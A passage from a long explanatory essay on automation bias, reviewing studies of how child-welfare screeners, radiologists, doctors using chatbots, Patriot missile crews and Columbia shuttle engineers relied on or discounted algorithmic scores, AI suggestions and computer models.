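The protection may also weaken as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the Allegheny hotline, found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones did. Following it closely isn't necessarily a mistake when the score is right, but a county cannot assume that new hires who have never worked without the tool would handle faulty scores as well as their predecessors did.

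### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Screeners' discretion could also let prejudice influence their decisions. To see what effect discretion had, Fogliato and colleagues calculated which referrals the county would have investigated if it had chosen the same number by taking those with the highest displayed scores.

| Share investigated | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
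|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Displayed score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The tool did not change the gap. Because staff also used other information, the gap was smaller than it would have been if they had followed the score alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises another study of the same county that reached a similar conclusion. The comparison with the score alone is hypothetical, since the county never meant the tool to make decisions by itself.

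Rittenhouse and colleagues followed the county until 2020 and reached a more favourable view of the tool. Before the county adopted it, staff were 5.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one with the same score involving a white child. The tool reduced that difference by 2.7 points, or 46%. The reduction was largest among referrals with the highest scores, where staff began to investigate more white families. Two of the three researchers disclose that they helped build the tool.

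The findings are compatible. Fogliato and colleagues' data end in 2017, and their table does not compare families with equal scores. The tool may have led staff to treat families with similar records more equally, while staff also corrected for the way its scores, based on past contact with public agencies, would send investigators disproportionately to Black families. Whether a smaller gap is better for children depends on how much danger they were in, and Rittenhouse and colleagues make no claim about whether the change left families better off.

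### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar tool protected children. Their trial covered 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The tool estimated each child's chance of removal from home within two years, which ranged from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The teams could see the scores only for a random selection of households.

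Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in the number of later reports or removals. The trial is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the tool prevented harm.

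The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it. But they chose to investigate high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and access to the score barely changed this. Access also did not increase the total number of investigations. The teams do seem to have chosen better with the score, because investigators, who did not see it, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access, compared with 6% when it did not.

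Grimon and Mills suggest that the score improved decisions, without making teams investigate the high scorers, by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history and leaving them more time to discuss what had changed. When the score was available, the teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events in their notes, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. A high score also didn't always mean that an investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been the subject of one in the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

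The law did not permit a trial in which decisions were based on the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that such decisions would have been worse than those the teams made with the score, but this estimate depends on assumptions about children whom nobody investigated. Their explanation of how the score helped is also tentative. Still, a researcher who measured only how often the teams agreed with the score would have concluded that they were ignoring it.

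### Evidence and authority without much use of the score

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers had independent evidence and the authority to use it, and a similar score rarely changed their decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of discussions about 207 reports. Teams could see a score for some of these reports, and they formed an opinion before they looked at it. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score then changed the decision.

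Caseworkers dismissed middling scores as uninformative. When a score contradicted their own view, they usually looked for reasons why it was wrong. Some of their reasons were good, such as that the tool did not take the new allegation into account. Others were guesses about how the tool worked, and several caseworkers wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view, so teams would probably not have challenged a wrong score that matched their own mistaken judgment.

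The order of events may explain part of the contrast with Larimer County, where teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. This is only a guess, because the counties differed in other ways. People with independent evidence and the authority to act on it can resist a wrong score, but they can also disregard a correct one.

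## Radiologists and other doctors given AI results

A radiologist can check an AI result against the scan, much as hotline screeners could check a score against a family's records. Researchers can take old scans with settled diagnoses and deliberately show doctors wrong AI results for them.

### A score, a mark or a place in the queue

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways of using AI to read mammograms. AI can replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read each scan, sort scans by risk before anyone reads them, or assist a radiologist by showing its output before the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

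The AI output may be a score for the whole scan, a diagnostic category, or marks on suspicious areas, sometimes with a score beside each. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Radiologists need a probability to compare a result with a cut-off, but they can choose which scans deserve a second look as long as riskier scans get higher scores.

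### Deliberately wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

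| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost no more accurate when it was right. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misclassified over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

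The radiologists never worked without suggestions, so the 60-point drop in the first row combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Someone who had no prior opinion of its accuracy and recognised that all ten were right could reasonably have put the chance of the next one being right at about 11 in 12, but only 70% of the remaining suggestions were right. Some of what looks like automation bias was therefore a sensible response to a misleading track record. That can't explain all of it, because the very experienced radiologists saw the same track record and found more of the errors in the images.

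The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have produced the right category for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings, with and without AI, of brain scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Experience seems to have protected these readers completely, but so few readings are weak evidence that experts are immune.

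### Better predictions without better diagnoses

Dratsch's experiment shows how wrong advice can affect doctors, but not whether they give AI too much weight in general. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists old chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and an AI system's probability for each condition. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinions of five experienced chest specialists.

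The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. An ideal decision-maker who combined each radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

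The average conceals two effects that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors, using a model of how radiologists update their estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's result is among patients with the disease than among those without it. For an ideal radiologist, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

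The first error is thus a form of discounting, in which radiologists give the AI's results too little weight. This error alone could not explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up with a better one than before.

The second error is treating the AI's result as independent evidence when both it and the radiologist's opinion come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts one patient's chance at 40%, and the AI then gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will count it in favour of disease, with a likelihood ratio of

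(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ 3.9.

With the estimated values of b and d, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to about 50%. But the AI's 30% is probably based on the same shadow. If so, it is evidence that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

The radiologists in the experiment did much the same. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, whereas ideal updating would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from theory, that an informative AI result can make decisions worse if people overlook how much it overlaps with what they already know.

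The specialists' opinions are an imperfect standard, especially for ambiguous X-rays, but the main results held when the researchers included only clear-cut cases. The explanation is less certain than the results because the researchers did not preregister how they would estimate the model. The radiologists had also seen the tool's output for fifty example patients but were otherwise new to it, and might have learned to use it better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, if radiologists use the tool as they did in the study, it would be best to leave most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

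The radiologists in Dratsch's study seem to trust AI too much and those in Agarwal's too little, but the same people could produce both results. A wrong suggestion can still move a radiologist from one category to the next, even if they give AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves. The form of the output may also matter, because a radiologist can simply accept a suggested category but has to interpret a probability of 30%.

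Doctors also discount AI outside radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

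### One reader or two

Accurate software does not guarantee better decisions, so hospitals need trials on real patients. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

The largest test of the newer systems is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The results below come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*,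 and from Sánchez, with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
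| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If mammograms had normally been read twice, this implies that only about one in eight got a second reading.

The 29% increase in cancers found at screening is too large to put down to chance (95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%). The evidence on cancers found between screenings is much less clear. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a fall of 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, and it narrowly passed this test. The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the work did not cause many more missed cancers, but does not establish that it reduced their number.

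Radiologists using AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Later screenings might have found some of the extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Such cancers are worth finding early if they would have grown. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

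The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together. The workload must have fallen mainly because of the sorting, but either could have helped radiologists find more cancers.

### Why sorting can work when verdicts don't

Suppose 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, and the 1,000 with the highest scores include 50 of those 60. One radiologist finds 70% of cancers, and a second finds half of those the first misses, so together they find 85%.

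| Who reads the mammograms | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist for all | 10,000 | 42 |
| A second for 1,000 chosen at random | 11,000 | 42.9 |
| A second for the 1,000 highest scores | 11,000 | 49.5 |
| Two radiologists for all | 20,000 | 51 |

Giving only the high-scoring mammograms a second reading provides most of the benefit of reading every mammogram twice, with 45% less work. But the score would be nearly useless for diagnosing cancer on its own, because 950 of the 1,000 women with high scores do not have it. A hospital that called back all 1,000 would frighten many women for every cancer it found.

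When a score is used only to decide which cases get more attention, its errors do less harm. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a second radiologist's time, and the first radiologist still has a 70% chance of finding a cancer that received a low score. The social workers in Larimer County may have benefited similarly when the score left them more time to discuss the difficult parts of a case.

The benefit depends on the first radiologist reading low-scoring mammograms as carefully as before. If the radiologist is reassured by the low scores and finds only four of the ten cancers in that group instead of seven, the total found drops from 49.5 to 46.5. That would still be better than one unaided reading of every mammogram, but three women would have cancers missed that a careful reading would have found.

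### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of carelessness among ten readers from Britain's public breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool's errors were genuine, but the researchers had deliberately included many of them: 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

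For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. These misses are errors of omission, like those Skitka's students made when their computer gave no alert. But readers did better with the tool on the false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of the women instead of 21%.

One explanation for why false alarms helped is that the tool marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly identified a suspicious area on it without the tool, compared with two when they used it.

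Both results also mean that readers called back fewer women the second time. They may have become more cautious about false alarms between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the tool, and no group read the mammograms twice without it. The eye-tracking evidence does little to show whether the tool was responsible. On the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, which seems too small a change to account for a 32-point fall in detection. Pesapane, however, says the evidence explains the mechanism.

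Redirecting a radiologist's gaze can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the cancer is in a suspicious area but leaves less time to find cancer elsewhere. Nearly half of Taib's cases were AI errors, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The Swedish radiologists must also have encountered some cancers that their AI missed, but they still found more cancers overall.

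### Errors planted in written advice

Training doctors to use AI critically does not seem to be enough to keep them from over-relying on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

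Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because the errors affected only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. But no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done with none.

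A warning about individual recommendations may help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9). The lights gave them new evidence about which advice was wrong, so the improvement may not mean they became better at spotting errors themselves. The lights also wouldn't help with an error that all the models shared.

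Another option is to withhold bad advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the researchers withheld every wrong AI prediction from clinicians, along with a few correct ones. This reduced the harm overall but increased the number of missed diagnoses, perhaps because clinicians found the absence of a prediction reassuring. A hospital could not copy the experiment exactly because, unlike the researchers, it would not know which predictions were wrong.

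Wrong advice can also change how doctors manage a patient without changing how they interpret the scan. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw incorrect risk estimates for breast scans. In 19.4% of the cases that they put in the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that audited only the categories would have missed most of these management changes. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, the score similarly made people more cautious even when their perception of the risk stayed the same.

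Asking clinicians how much they trust the advice may not reveal over-reliance either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied little on AI. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own field, which probably made the advice easier to check.

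### Does skill decline?

Doctors who get used to AI might become worse at working without it, a possibility that Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect. The best-known evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced AI that flagged possible growths, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

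The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop, but a change in patients might. The second group included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but there may have been others they did not measure. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, and doctors found cancer in eight patients afterwards, compared with six before. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but there is no sign in them that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

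Even a real decline might not be a loss overall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may get less practice at spotting growths but pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. But the Polish study did not show that doctors had shifted their attention to anything useful. In a published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis, not settling the question.

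A larger Norwegian study found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
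| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because the three with the lowest initial rates performed few of the last examinations, which raised the group's average. The difference from the first phase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

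For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a growth runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would take their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The study found no evidence of lost skill, but it does not rule out a drop of about 5 points, slightly smaller than the 6-point drop reported in Poland.

The studies also measured unaided performance at different stages. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and critics of AI.

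If doctors get worse at unaided examinations while they are using AI for others, some randomised trials will have exaggerated AI's benefits. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues have suggested that part of this 8-point gap could reflect weaker performance in the examinations without AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had previously used it.

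## Patriot missile crews and Columbia shuttle managers in 2003

In March 2003, American soldiers operating a Patriot missile battery had about a minute to decide whether an icon on their screen represented an incoming missile. They fired and killed two British airmen. Two months earlier, engineers working for NASA had two weeks to consider a computer model's prediction of severe damage to the space shuttle Columbia. They concluded that the prediction was exaggerated, managers took no action, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

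### How a Patriot battery recognised a missile

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station. A computer classifies each object the radar tracks and, as MIT Technology Review describes, shows the results to the operators as icons. The battery also sends coded signals to aircraft, and friendly ones reply automatically, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

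Patriot's semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more cluttered airspace, where a computer is more likely to misidentify objects, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

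The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, estimated that friendly objects in the sky over Iraq in 2003 outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, a system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would still produce as many false alarms as real ones.

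Patriot did better than that. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but this figure is rough because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The two mistakes were still 18% of the engagements.

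The system's reliability also depended on the kind of target. It had classified ten of the 11 targets as ballistic missiles, nine of them correctly. It had wrongly classified the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. One case cannot establish an error rate, but the system's successes against ballistic missiles gave crews no reason to trust it when it classified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

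### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning.

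The crew's check was weaker than it looked. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply in classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the missing reply was not separate evidence that the computer was right. Radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made a similar mistake when they counted the same shadow twice. Other evidence was hard to get because the crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

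If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Ministry of Defence found that crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile might have killed them. If a crew values the lives in the aircraft as highly as its own, the cut-off formula D/(D + L) gives 1/2. A crew should then fire only if the icon is more likely to be right than wrong, but this crew had no figure for how often the icon was right.

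After this incident, commanders tried to add a human check. Hawley describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but had forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's radar found an American F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

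US Central Command gave a slightly different account, in which a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The classification was wrong in both accounts, but Hawley's also includes a second mistake, about what the machine would do next. Teaching the officer to doubt the icon might not have prevented that second mistake.

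### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three weaknesses: the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) performed very poorly, batteries had little information from other radars and aircraft, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control. People misidentified targets too. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

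The Army already knew about these weaknesses. Hawley reports that tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but that the developers had not fully corrected the problem and operator training had not covered it. An Army briefing from July 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises. It advised crews to operate the system manually.

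Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, calls the crews' behaviour automation bias, but puts much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and said it had followed the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both findings can be right, because a crew can correctly follow rules that call for too much trust in the machine.

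It is harder to judge how much the crew over-relied on the icon, given what they knew at the time, because no comparison crew faced the same minute without one. The crew also had nothing like the gauges that plainly contradicted the computer's wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment with students, so much of their error may have come from a lack of evidence rather than a failure to look at it.

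The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes as a step back from full automation. It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, but they don't have to put the launchers on standby. More drastically, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. A longer war might have shown the danger of discounting the system.

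### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot and can also fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how organisations affect reliance on similar technology. The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each object, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working properly.

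The Navy's policy of trusting people over the machine is little help when people misread correct information. It did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending.

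In a more recent case, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels and shot it down, then narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the first aircraft ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors on watch did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working.

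A missing reply is stronger evidence that an object is hostile when the equipment is more reliable. Suppose enemy missiles never reply, and friendly aircraft fail to reply a fraction f of the time. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 1/f, or by 100 if f is 1%. If the ship's equipment is broken and no reply can get through, f is 1 and a missing reply is not evidence. The 1991 manual told sailors this, but it also told them to assume that an object was hostile if time was short and they could not get the right reply.

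Training mattered on the Gettysburg too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up to correct a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

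The contrast between the services supports the conclusion that training and doctrine affect whose judgement prevails when people and the machine disagree. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because the crews worked in different conditions and there were too few accidents to compare the two services' error rates fairly.

### What Crater predicted

About 81 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the weekend, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the foam's size and put its speed at about 511 miles per hour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found these estimates remarkably accurate.

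The analysts then used a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Engineers had calibrated it with impact tests on small pieces of debris, of about 3 cubic inches, and normally used it before launch to assess the danger from ice on the fuel tank. The larger of Boeing's two estimates for the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches:

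20 × 16 × 6 = 1,920 cubic inches, and 1,920/3 = 640.

The foam was therefore up to 640 times the volume of the test debris. The Board's best estimate was 400 times, which would make a piece of the same shape more than seven times as long, wide and thick.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. If that was right, the heat of re-entry could burn through the shuttle's aluminium frame. The engineers discounted the prediction for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests, so they regarded it as conservative. It also did not account for a denser and much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

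The second reason was valid but limited, and the first relied on tests with far smaller debris. Those tests could not show whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from debris with 400 times the volume, or would underestimate it.

Giving Crater little weight may have been reasonable, since the model was unreliable for debris of this size. But the engineers then relied mostly on their own estimate, which was also unreliable because nobody had seen such a big piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in the ascent. With two unreliable estimates, they should have been very unsure. Instead, they assumed that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin, although they still wanted to know exactly where it had hit, since some places were more vulnerable than others.

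A different calculation, for the front edge of the wing, turned out to matter more. This edge had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles, and engineers had a similar model for them, calibrated in 1984 with ice. It indicated that debris would penetrate a panel at an angle of more than 15 degrees. The analysts considered 15 possible impacts, and the only one on the front edge was at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that a panel could withstand foam at angles of up to 21 degrees, which was just enough to cover the impact that the model had flagged. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this new limit, but nobody analysed the panels further.

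The foam had in fact hit the front edge. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports that foam punched a hole in a panel during an impact test that July.

### From the analysts to the managers

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to Don McCormack, who ran the flight's engineering support room. McCormack then briefed the senior managers responsible for the flight, the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised one of the engineers' slides in particular. Its title said that test data indicated conservatism, and only the last line gave the volumes of the foam and the test debris. The tests barely applied, but anyone who read only the title would have been reassured by them.

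The result became more reassuring at each step:

| Step | Conclusion about the damage |
|---|---|
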